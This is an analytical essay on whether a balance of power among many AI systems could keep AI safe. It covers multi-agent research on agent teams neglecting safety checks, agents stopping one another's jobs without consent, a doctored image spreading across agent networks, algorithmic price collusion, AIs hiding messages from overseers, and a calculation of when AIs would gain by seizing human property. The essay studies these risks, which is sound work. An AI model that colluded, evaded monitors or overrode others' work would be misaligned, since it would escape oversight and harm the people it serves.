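
### Is a dominant AI the wrong thing to align?

Foresight argues that even a perfectly aligned singleton would be a mistake. In its chapter, it notes that political philosophers spent centuries asking who should rule before they questioned whether anyone had to. It compares the search for an AI with perfect goals to a search for an angel, citing James Madison's defense of the US Constitution, "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Since rulers are not angels either, the drafters designed institutions to check one another.

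According to a note to the chapter, civilization has no *utility function*, a single measure of how good each outcome is. Foresight thinks this makes civilization safer, because its institutions keep negotiating among different aims instead of pursuing one without limit.

Better alignment could even concentrate power. If the company that developed the supermarket's agents told them to favor its own suppliers, a model that obeyed its developer perfectly would do so in all 1,000 stores, while a model that served its customers, or refused dishonest instructions from anyone, would not. Alignment therefore protects people from an AI's owner only if the owner chooses goals that limit their own power.

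This reply works well against a plan to put one AI in charge of the world, but less well against most alignment work in 2026, which aims to make products many customers can use safely. Developers could align thousands of AIs separately.

Foresight's concern about concentrated power still applies to the few companies that train those AIs. A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland operations, replied that Anthropic could not provide the redacted information because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Even elected legislators must therefore rely on the company and the assessors it admits.

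### Where the two approaches meet

Tomašev and colleagues share much of Foresight's view. They point out that most alignment methods assume one powerful system, and argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents. For example, one agent could collect a company's filings, another could extract the figures and a third could analyze them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. The researchers call a network that can do this across all kinds of human work a *patchwork AGI*. It might arrive so gradually that nobody notices at first.

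*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes running AI agents in a controlled market with four layers of protection: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, classifies these markets by whether people designed them and how freely they connect to the human economy.

Many of the market rules resemble Foresight's. Agents get only the access their roles require, and smart contracts release payment when a task is complete. An agent that takes on risky work deposits money, which it loses if it misbehaves. If activity becomes dangerously fast, automatic circuit breakers slow or stop the market. The paper suggests that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can see transactions more easily than they can see a model's goals.

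But the paper requires developers to align every agent as well. One reason is that a simple program cannot judge the quality of complex work, so the paper's contracts use an *AI judge* to decide whether an agent gets paid. Other agents might manipulate that judge, so the market still depends on an AI that people can trust. The researchers also worry that safety checks will make careful agents slower and more expensive, so that careless ones win customers. They suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for, but acknowledge that the risks are hard to price.

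Some of the resemblance to Foresight's ideas comes from Drexler, Foresight's co-founder, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite. He argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many specialized AI services than from one agent. Tomašev and colleagues also draw on *cooperative AI*, a field that studies how agents can understand one another, communicate, make credible promises and build institutions. Its researchers share Foresight's interest in credible promises, but also warn that the same skills could help agents collude. The two communities have also met in person. *Foresight Crypto, AI, and Security Workshop*, by Duettmann and King, lists employees of OpenAI and Anthropic among the participants at an event that Miller chaired.

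In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar position by a different argument. They call alignment "only one part" of a broad set of defenses, and they consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected part. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think alignment and restrictions on access will be enough.

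The supermarket could become more resilient by keeping two weeks of stock and some employees who can order by phone. These measures would help whether the agents failed because of bad goals, a hacker or a power cut, and staff could respond without first knowing the cause.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not share Foresight's expectations about AI. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, objected to treating AI as something like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Foresight's chapter treats future AIs in much this way, as new players with goals of their own. Yet Foresight, like Kapoor and Narayanan, recommends stronger institutions and defenses outside the model, which suggests these measures are worthwhile under quite different forecasts.

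### Which disagreements are real?

Some of the dispute is only about where additional funding should go. A developer can train a model carefully and also limit its access, and the supermarket benefits from both. Most alignment researchers could accept secure kernels, competing suppliers and emergency stocks without changing their view of AI.

The disagreement about goals is more serious. Foresight claims that people can stop worrying about AIs' goals once all dealings are voluntary and nobody dominates. Tomašev and colleagues want both good rules and aligned agents. Their view is safer, because a market's judges and monitors will often be AIs too. Experiments on groups of agents can test whether good rules restrain badly motivated members, but only at current models' level of ability.

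They also disagree about compulsion. In the market that Tomašev and colleagues propose, every agent must register under a verified legal owner. Overseers can halt trading, and regulators can tax anyone who accumulates too much computing power. Foresight prefers parties that watch one another, because someone could capture a central authority. Tomašev and colleagues recognize this danger but have no full solution. Foresight's voluntary watchers, however, may fail to stop a powerful member that refuses to cooperate.

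The deepest disagreement is about how quickly one AI could outgrow the others. Bostrom argues that this could happen suddenly, in which case a balance among many AIs may be only temporary and the winner's goals would decide the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues argue that people and organizations change too slowly for that, which would give institutions more time to adapt.

The evidence so far is mixed. According to White, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated that AI's contribution to research caused most of the acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues report that when AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A doubled rate of progress is much slower than a takeover within days, but it could still leave governments and hospitals too little time to build the defenses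 that Foresight's strategy requires.

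## Would many AIs restrain one another and leave people a place?

Even if no AI suddenly outgrows the rest, a world of many AIs could go badly for people. The AIs might cooperate at people's expense, or they might compete honestly and leave people with nothing to sell that anyone wants to buy.

### When do rivals restrain one another?

A balance of power works best when its members want different things, can see when one of them breaks the rules, and can punish the offender. For example, an auditor restrains a bank only if the auditor gets no share of a fraud, can read the accounts, and can act on what the auditor finds.

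*Cooperation with and between AGI's*, a blog post replying to the book, points out that the US Constitution depends on politicians having a limited ability to collude. It compares the position people might end up in to that of cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care, but people also talk to one another and decide to spay cats, and cats cannot influence that decision. The Foresight Institute thinks people have one advantage over animals, which is the chance to set boundaries with the future minds they create.

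Like the supermarket's five models, AI inspectors protect people much better if they fail independently. Suppose each of five inspectors misses a dangerous flaw in 10% of cases. If they are independent, all five miss it in only 1 case in 100,000, but if they are copies that overlook the same things, all five miss it in 1 case in 10. Most real groups would fall in between. If the inspectors share a blind spot that covers 2% of cases, they will miss the flaw in at least 2% of cases, however many inspectors there are.

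Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to train the best ones. Some models also learn from other models' output. Both can spread the same weaknesses to many agents. The paper describes an experiment in which one doctored image could compromise a network of up to a million agents, because each victim passed it on in routine exchanges. If the number of victims doubles with each round of exchanges, one becomes about a million in 20 rounds.

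*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested a simple way to make agents act less alike. In each of 24 groups, nine agents chose between two options, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. The agents received either one random number for the whole group or a different number each. About as many agents chose A with different numbers (158 of 216) as with a shared one (160), but different numbers mixed the choices within groups enough for nine groups to finish every job. Varying what agents see can therefore make their choices less uniform, but it does not give them different goals.

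### Collusion without an agreement

AIs with competing owners do not necessarily compete with one another. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices automatically. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, this raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. The programs had apparently learned to keep prices high.

In a simplified example of how this can happen, two stations each sell 1,000 liters an hour at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns $100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes every customer, it earns $160 an hour until the other matches the cut, and then both earn $80 an hour. If the rival takes five hours to respond, the first station gains $300 in that time. If the rival's software responds within a minute, the first station gains at most $1 and then earns $20 an hour less than before, so neither station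 has much reason to cut its price.

This works like Tit for Tat, except that here drivers pay for the cooperation. Visible breaches and quick punishment help rivals keep any bargain, including a bargain against outsiders. The book's safeguards rely on both to keep AIs honest, so they could also help AIs collude. People may not notice such a bargain, because AI models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

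The petrol programs were far simpler than today's AI agents, and Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on AI collusion is speculative or uses simple settings. The petrol case shows that separate owners are not a sufficient safeguard, but it is weak evidence about whether advanced AIs would unite against humanity.

*Cooperation with and between AGI's* criticizes the book for giving little advice on preventing collusion, and draws on Drexler's suggestions. Several different AIs would propose answers and others would criticize them, so that a single honest critic could expose a deception. Each AI would see only the information its task requires and would keep no memory between tasks, so it could not return a favor. The post gives these ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution. But removing memory conflicts with the book's plan, in which agents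 keep their promises partly because others remember who broke one.

### Who checks when everyone could?

Checks can also fail because each agent leaves them to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model: a manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

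No program could both catch 95% of sepsis cases and stay within the $100,000 budget. Of the 100 patients in the test group, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, for a total of at least $108,000. The agents had to decide how much safety to give up for savings.

The team running on Claude Mythos Preview wrote software that caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's did, or 16 to 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the less capable Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' teams scored 12 to 17 points below their single agents. Testing one agent therefore doesn't reliably predict what a team of its copies will do.

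To find out why, the researchers had another model read the agents' records. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice the harm, or fix it once they noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task but explained the results of the news task less well. Srinivasan and colleagues call the problem *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on why bystanders often fail to help in an emergency.

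Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help on the sepsis task either. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one programmer who had the authority to change any part of the program. This result casts some doubt on Foresight's defenses, which rely on many parties watching one another. But the agents in this experiment shared one goal and gained nothing by exposing a colleague's mistake, so rivals might check one another more carefully.

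#### One agent per person

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to the world Foresight envisions by giving each user a separate agent. They built 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for something limited, such as appointments at a full clinic, and compared these groups of agents with one agent that served everyone. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 as a share of the best possible outcome. In these results, the separate agents could message one another.

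| What the users shared | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI research jobs | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% |

In a fourth setting, which involved group meals and trips, separate agents honored a particular user's request about half as often as a single agent did. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25% when groups sharing the research budget grew from four agents to sixteen.

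Agents sharing that budget could also stop or shrink one another's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it. A capability designer would remove the permission, but the agents would then have to bargain for resources instead of taking them from one another, and these agents bargained badly.

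More detailed instructions made a large difference at the clinic, where the separate Opus 5 agents then succeeded 95% of the time, better than the single agent had done without those instructions. A lead agent that directed the others also improved use of the research budget. However, Paliskara and colleagues note that a system that arises on its own may lack a leader or common instructions.

Neither experiment gave agents a reason to unite against people. The results suggest that current agents would struggle to organize a large conspiracy but would also be unreliable guards. Both weaknesses may shrink as models and the software around them improve, and nobody knows which will shrink first.

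### What could people still sell?

The book's main economic reason for optimism is comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or draw 20 diagrams in an hour, while a person, Rosa, can finish only two of either. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to draw one diagram it could write five reports, while Rosa could write only one.

They agree to trade three reports for each diagram, and both gain. Rosa spends an hour drawing two diagrams and receives six reports, three times as many as she could have written in that hour. The AI spends 3.6 minutes writing the reports instead of 6 minutes drawing the diagrams.

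The AI trades with Rosa because its time is limited. But software is easy to copy, so anyone who needs more of the AI's time can pay for more computing. If an hour of the AI costs $1 and sellers compete, each report will sell for about a cent. Rosa, who writes two an hour, would earn two cents. If she drew diagrams instead, which would sell for five cents each, she would still earn only 10 cents an hour. Her comparative advantage is in diagrams, but that doesn't guarantee she will earn enough to buy food.

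Her pay depends on the price of computing.

| Cost of one AI hour | Price of a report | Rosa's hourly pay for reports | Rosa's hourly pay for diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| $100 | $1 | $2 | $10 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $20 | $100 |

People could therefore earn good wages for a long time if demand for AI work grew faster than the supply of chips and electricity. They could also do work that customers prefer a person to do, such as performing live music. But AI companies would be buying land and energy too, which could make Rosa's food and heating more expensive.

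*Gaming the Future* argues that advanced AIs may still cooperate with people if human complexity "contributes at all" to the AIs' goals. This argument leaves out the cost of dealing with people. If a person's report is worth one cent to an AI and checking it costs two, the AI is better off without the report.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simple model in which wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that people's economic position is safe.

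### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

People who lose paid work could lose more than their income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Companies need people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and respect their rights.

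Voting and consumer choice also keep institutions responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues think this mutual dependence may matter more. Their example is the *rentier state*, whose government gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it has less reason to listen to them. Many governments could be in the same position if AI companies paid most taxes and machines did most police work. Obedient machines would also carry out orders that human soldiers can refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

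They make a similar argument about culture. A belief that ruined its followers used to spread less as their communities failed. If AIs produce and pass on most ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading even without healthy human communities to sustain it.

People as a group can lose influence without any collusion, even if each AI does exactly what its owner asks and each decision to use one is sensible by itself. For example, a company may replace its staff because its competitors have, and a government may automate its army because a rival has.

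This seriously challenges the book's claim that civilization is a superintelligence already aligned with human interests. The book attributes this alignment to voluntary cooperation. But Rosa's freedom to refuse a bad job offer protects her partly because the employer needs somebody to do the work. If an AI can do it for cents, she can still refuse, but she has nothing to bargain with.

History gives the argument only partial support. Norway was a well-established democracy before it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one, but its government still depends on Norwegians to staff it. Many countries also support retired people, but retired people vote, and the workers who pay for them hope to retire too. These examples show that good institutions can survive when a country depends less on its people, but no country has yet reached the point of barely depending on them.

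#### Replies

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to adapt their institutions. But the argument about dependence requires only that AI eventually becomes cheaper than people at most kinds of work, and there was little sign of a pause in 2026.

A more common answer is that governments can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* compares such answers to a shell game. Economists expect the state to protect people from markets, and others expect culture to restrain the state, but AI could make markets, the state and culture less dependent on people all at once.

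In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the argument and knows of no good solution. He thinks the problem is especially hard for anyone who rejects every collective method of steering the future. Foresight accepts some collective methods, such as constitutions and shared defenses, but its distrust of central authority leaves it with fewer ways to respond.

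### How would the book keep people in the game?

The Foresight Institute recommends strengthening people's position rather than weakening AI systems, for example by giving people AI assistants. These assistants could help Rosa find customers she would otherwise miss, but they can't make her reports worth more than a cent. The proposal also assumes that the assistants are loyal to her. If they secretly favor their developer or one another, she may be worse off than if she had negotiated herself, and the goals of AIs would matter in every deal.

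A second proposal is to enhance people through biotechnology and neurotechnology. The chapter leaves open whether "we" will be ordinary humans, people with AI assistance, or some combination of human and machine. Enhancement would have to keep up with AI, which is difficult because companies can copy a better model onto thousands of computers overnight, while brains have to be enhanced one at a time. Foresight Institute's closing chapter raises the possibility that altered human minds will dominate unaltered ones. People who didn't want an implant would be formally free to refuse it, but they might then be unable to earn a living.

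The book also relies on property rights, which could let people live on what they own. Suppose people currently receive all of an economy's output of 100. If output grows to 1,000 and their share falls to 15%, they receive 150, which is 50% more than before. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, because people live well but no longer direct most of the economy. Many people would accept that outcome if ownership is widespread and lasts.

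The closing chapter's reasoning implies that ownership will last only if AIs expect to gain more from respecting it than from trying to overthrow it. In this example, AIs would gain 150 by seizing people's property. If they would lose 600 by trying and failing, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. The chance of success could rise as AIs take over the courts, the police and the power supply, so property rights would need protection that does not depend entirely on AIs.

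Ownership is the most practical of these proposals because it needs no new biology and people can start now. Drexler's "Inheritance Day" would at least give everyone a share of space's resources. But broad ownership, and legal protection for it, will be much easier to win while employers and governments still need people.

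## Can AI be decentralized while computing power is concentrated?

To own a share of an AI economy, people will need to own some of the computers that run it, but a few companies own most of them. This concentration is also a problem for the balance of power that Foresight seeks. *Gaming the Future* calls for AI controlled by many parties, but its AI chapter describes the starting point as a world of "centralized giants", whose size lets them gather the data for increasingly powerful systems.

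### Four meanings of "decentralized"

Suppose a cooperative of Chilean winegrowers wants an AI to predict frost. It downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and runs it on computers rented from Amazon. Whether this counts as decentralized AI depends on which question one asks.

| Question | The winegrowers' case | What they risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model? | Moonshot | Moonshot stops publishing new models |
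| Who can run it? | Anyone with a large enough computer | They cannot afford one |
| Who owns the hardware? | Amazon | Amazon raises the price or ends the rental |
| Who sets the rules? | Amazon and several governments | One of them forbids the arrangement |

Such mixtures are common. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread.

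Many people who are free to download a model also can't run it. Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same family, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.4 terabytes of memory, as much as 22 good laptops have.

Foresight Institute says voluntary cooperation can break down if one party grows so large that "the rest of the world is not much bigger". By this rough test, hardware matters more than access to models. If a million people each run one copy of a model and a company runs ten million copies, everybody has access, but the company can still do ten times as much as all of them together. Ten owners who must obey the same government may also act as one. The balance of power in *Gaming the Future* therefore requires many owners of hardware under several independent authorities. It also requires a few independent developers, so that nobody depends on one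 company's willingness to publish its models, but it doesn't require everyone to train models.

### Can specialists compete with giants?

*Gaming the Future* bases its hope for decentralized AI partly on specialization. Most AI systems perform a particular service with limited time and resources, and the book considers it at least possible that they will stay separate. Decentralized systems can also reward people for local knowledge that a company in California lacks, such as winegrowers who know which slope freezes first.

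That knowledge is valuable, but the growers can type it into a general-purpose model. They then get a better frost forecast, while the model's owner still supplies most of the intelligence. The newsletter Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Local knowledge may earn specialists a good living without giving them enough power to balance the largest AI companies.

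#### The Bitcoin comparison

The authors' other example is Bitcoin, which they say became the system with the most computing power in the world by paying people to contribute. Bitcoin's "miners" run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds a valid answer adds the next block of transactions to the ledger and receives new coins.

These payments have attracted a lot of hardware. In the mid-2020s, Bitcoin miners used roughly 16 gigawatts of power on average. That is about eight times the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Bitcoin shows that payments can attract this much hardware without anyone in charge.

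But most mining machines can only make these guesses, so they cannot train a neural network. Mining is also unusually easy to divide among machines, because each guess is independent, a machine has to report only a successful guess, and anyone can check it immediately. Training is harder to divide because each step builds on the previous one, so the machines have to keep exchanging results.

Mining has not stayed very decentralized either. The network adds about 144 blocks a day, so a miner with a millionth of its computing power would find one every 19 years on average. Most miners therefore join pools that share the rewards. In the mid-2020s, two pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together often found about half of all blocks. Bitmain, the company behind AntPool, also makes most of the world's mining machines.

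A pool does not own its members' machines, however. In June 2014, a pool called GHash.io reached about half of the network's power, enough to interfere with transactions. Many miners left, and its share fell. Duettmann hopes to see this kind of correction when one party grows too strong. It worked because the miners could move their machines to another pool within minutes. The winegrowers would lose access to Amazon's chips if they left.

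### Who owns the computing power?

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 5 million at the end of 2025, or roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that about 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers was located in the United States and 15% in China.

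The book's test gives different answers for companies and countries.

| Holder | Share of AI computing | What everyone else has, compared with the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 3 times as much |
| Five American companies | 71% | 0.4 times as much |
| All sites in the United States | 75% | A third as much |

No company has more computing power than all the others combined, so a coalition against Google could have far more than Google does. But if the American government took control of the computers on its territory, a coalition against the United States could not have that advantage. The balance among companies therefore depends on the government choosing not to take control of those computers.

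Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total. This excludes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the overall American advantage in computing power at nine to one. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. Even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

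The largest sites differ even more. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They counted the buildings' cooling units in satellite images, then used the count to estimate how much power the buildings could use and, from that, how many chips were inside. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Huawei's site.

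According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a factor of 14 is 3.8 doublings, or about 27 months. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, was indeed the largest in August 2024, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. China's best models are much closer, but by this measure its largest sites are more than two years behind. The gap may not close soon, since *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

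#### Rivals as landlords

AI developers often rent computing power from their competitors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Anthropic gets its computing mainly from Amazon and Google, although Google trains competing models. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, rents computing to both Anthropic and Google. A developer can compete for years with a company it rents from, but it is poorly placed to restrain that company if the company decides to break the rules.

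At the end of 2025, the five leading labs together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of the world's total. Most computing power is therefore outside the labs, but the same few companies own much of it.

### Can distant machines train a model together?

Owners of small amounts of hardware could try to pool it. In ordinary training, many chips each hold a copy of the model, process different text, and calculate how their copy's parameters should change. The chips average these changes and update every copy before the next step. Inside a data center, special cables carry the changes between chips quickly.

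Exchanging changes over the internet takes far longer than calculating them. If the model has 10 billion parameters and the change to each takes two bytes, one set of changes is 20 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at one gigabit per second. Over 100,000 steps, sending alone would take 185 days.

A method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces this problem.

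1. Every site starts with the same model.
2. Each site trains its own copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
3. The sites send one another the total change in their copies.
4. They average these changes, update the shared model, and start again.

Exchanging changes only every 500 steps cuts the 185 days to about nine hours. Compressing the changes saves more time. In the original experiments, eight groups of machines did about as well this way as with constant communication.

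But if the copies train separately for too long, they drift apart and the average becomes less useful. Fast sites have to wait for slow ones or carry on with outdated results. Each site normally needs enough memory for the whole model, which rules out home computers for the largest models. If strangers can join, the system also has to detect anyone who submits junk results to collect a reward.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026, was the largest run of its kind at the time. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, and contributors were paid through a blockchain, much as the book's Bitcoin example suggests.

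By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²), or about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, about 1,000 times as many. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done Covenant-72B's training calculations in about 11 minutes.

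Distributed training may still become more important because roughly 6 million H100-equivalents belong to owners other than the five largest American ones. A third of that would exceed what OpenAI used. However, some of this hardware belongs to companies such as SpaceX and CoreWeave that already serve the leading labs. Large companies can also use the same methods to connect their own sites, so improvements in distributed training do not necessarily favor small owners.

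### Is a lag of a few months short enough?

People who cannot train a leading model can wait for an open-weight one. To measure that wait, Raschka compares each open model with the first public closed model that reached the same score. The lag on release day was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

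Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the public ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. These comparisons exclude unreleased models, so the true lag may be longer.

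The effect of a lag depends on how fast AI is improving. If the useful work a model can do doubles every *D* months, a leader who is *L* months ahead can do 2^(L/D) times as much with each copy of its model.

| Doubling time | 3-month lag | 9-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

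A three-month lag therefore allows a balance of power if progress is slow, but could be decisive if AIs begin to improve one another rapidly. Nobody knows the right doubling time, because useful work is hard to measure.

Hardware makes the gap larger. If the leader can also run nine times as many copies, a three-month lag with a yearly doubling lets it do 10.7 times as much total work. Removing the lag would reduce this only to nine times. At that pace, publishing models sooner would narrow the gap much less than spreading chip ownership would.

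A tenfold advantage in computing power would not necessarily let the leader take over, because a correct proof about an operating system kernel holds against ten attackers as well as one. The advantage would matter more in a contest to develop weapons or persuade voters, where no proof protects the weaker side.

### Wider access and dangerous abilities

Wider access also gives dangerous people better tools. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model or enforce its safeguards. If one user in a million would attempt a serious attack, a company that serves 1,000 carefully chosen organizations will probably have no such users, while a model with 10 million users will have about ten. The open model GLM-5.3 has already turned unreleased Firefox fixes into attacks.

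The hardware figures make this worry more serious. Counterbalancing a large power requires millions of chips, but a single attack may need only a few. Publishing a model's weights can therefore give a small attacker most of what it needs while doing little to help a small country resist a large one. A shorter lag also reduces the defenders' head start.

Supporters of open models reply, reasonably, that closed models leave users dependent on the models' owners. The winegrowers can keep running the version of Kimi they downloaded even if Moonshot changes its policy. Outside researchers can also examine an open model's internals without asking permission. These are strong arguments for publishing models with modest dangers, but weaker ones for publishing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

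AI can have more owners without giving everyone unlimited access. Ten countries could each run a strong model in their own secure data centers, under their own laws, without publishing its weights. This would do more to balance power than another downloadable model, and would put fewer dangerous tools in private hands. But it would cost far more than Foresight's regional hubs for AI researchers, and ordinary people would have to trust their governments not to use the models against them.

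## What happens to voluntary cooperation if a few people can cause mass destruction?

Spreading power among many parties is safe only if no single party can destroy the rest. Someone who refuses an ordinary deal harms few other people. If one baker in a city won't sell bread, people can buy it from another. But if one person could start a pandemic that killed a billion people, everyone's safety would depend on every person with that ability choosing not to use it.

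A technology is *offense-dominant* if attacking with it takes far fewer resources than preventing or surviving the attack. Such technologies are the hardest case for Foresight's strategy, because a balance of power does little to restrain an attacker who needs no allies and does not fear retaliation.

### How many attempts would defenders have to stop?

Suppose a million people have the skill and equipment to attempt mass destruction, and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 10% a year. If better tools give 100 million people the same ability, there would be about ten attempts a year on average. To keep the yearly chance of a successful attack at 1%, defenders would have to stop 99.9% of attempts.

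| Capable people | Expected attempts per year | Share to stop for a 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10 million | 1 | 99% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 100 | 99.99% |

The figure of one in ten million is only an illustration, and many attackers would fail even if no one stopped them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons in the 1990s failed.

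Changing people's minds would help little. If half of the would-be attackers among the 100 million gave up, there would still be five attempts a year, and the chance of at least one attempt in a given year would fall only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

### Two traps

*Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, calls the first trap "small kills all", in which ever smaller groups become able to cause ever greater destruction. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and a large industrial effort, but biotechnology needs much less, and atom-by-atom manufacturing might one day turn ordinary materials into weapons. The chapter also warns of cheap armed drones and of hackers who take over millions of self-driving cars.

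*Gaming the Future* treats a world government that watches everyone as a second trap rather than a solution. Such a government would include some malicious people, and its power would attract others who want to abuse it. Criminals could blackmail its honest officials. Countries that feared a takeover might attack before it was complete. The book cites Hanson's warning that a world government would be a single point of failure, so if it destroyed itself, it could destroy civilization too. Hanson's best guess is that the temptation to centralize power is the "Great Filter", an obstacle that would explain why people have found no alien civilizations.

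Having many governments is safer than having one if the damage from a failure stays within one country, but not if it spreads to the others. Suppose every government has an independent 1% chance of ruining itself in a given decade. A single world government would then have a 1% chance of ruining everyone, while ten separate governments would almost never all fail together. But if any one of the ten could take the others down with it, the risk to everyone would be about 9.6%. Hanson's argument is therefore strong for tyranny, which borders can contain, but weak for an engineered pandemic, which would spread across them.

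### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. He counts an event as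 devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade.

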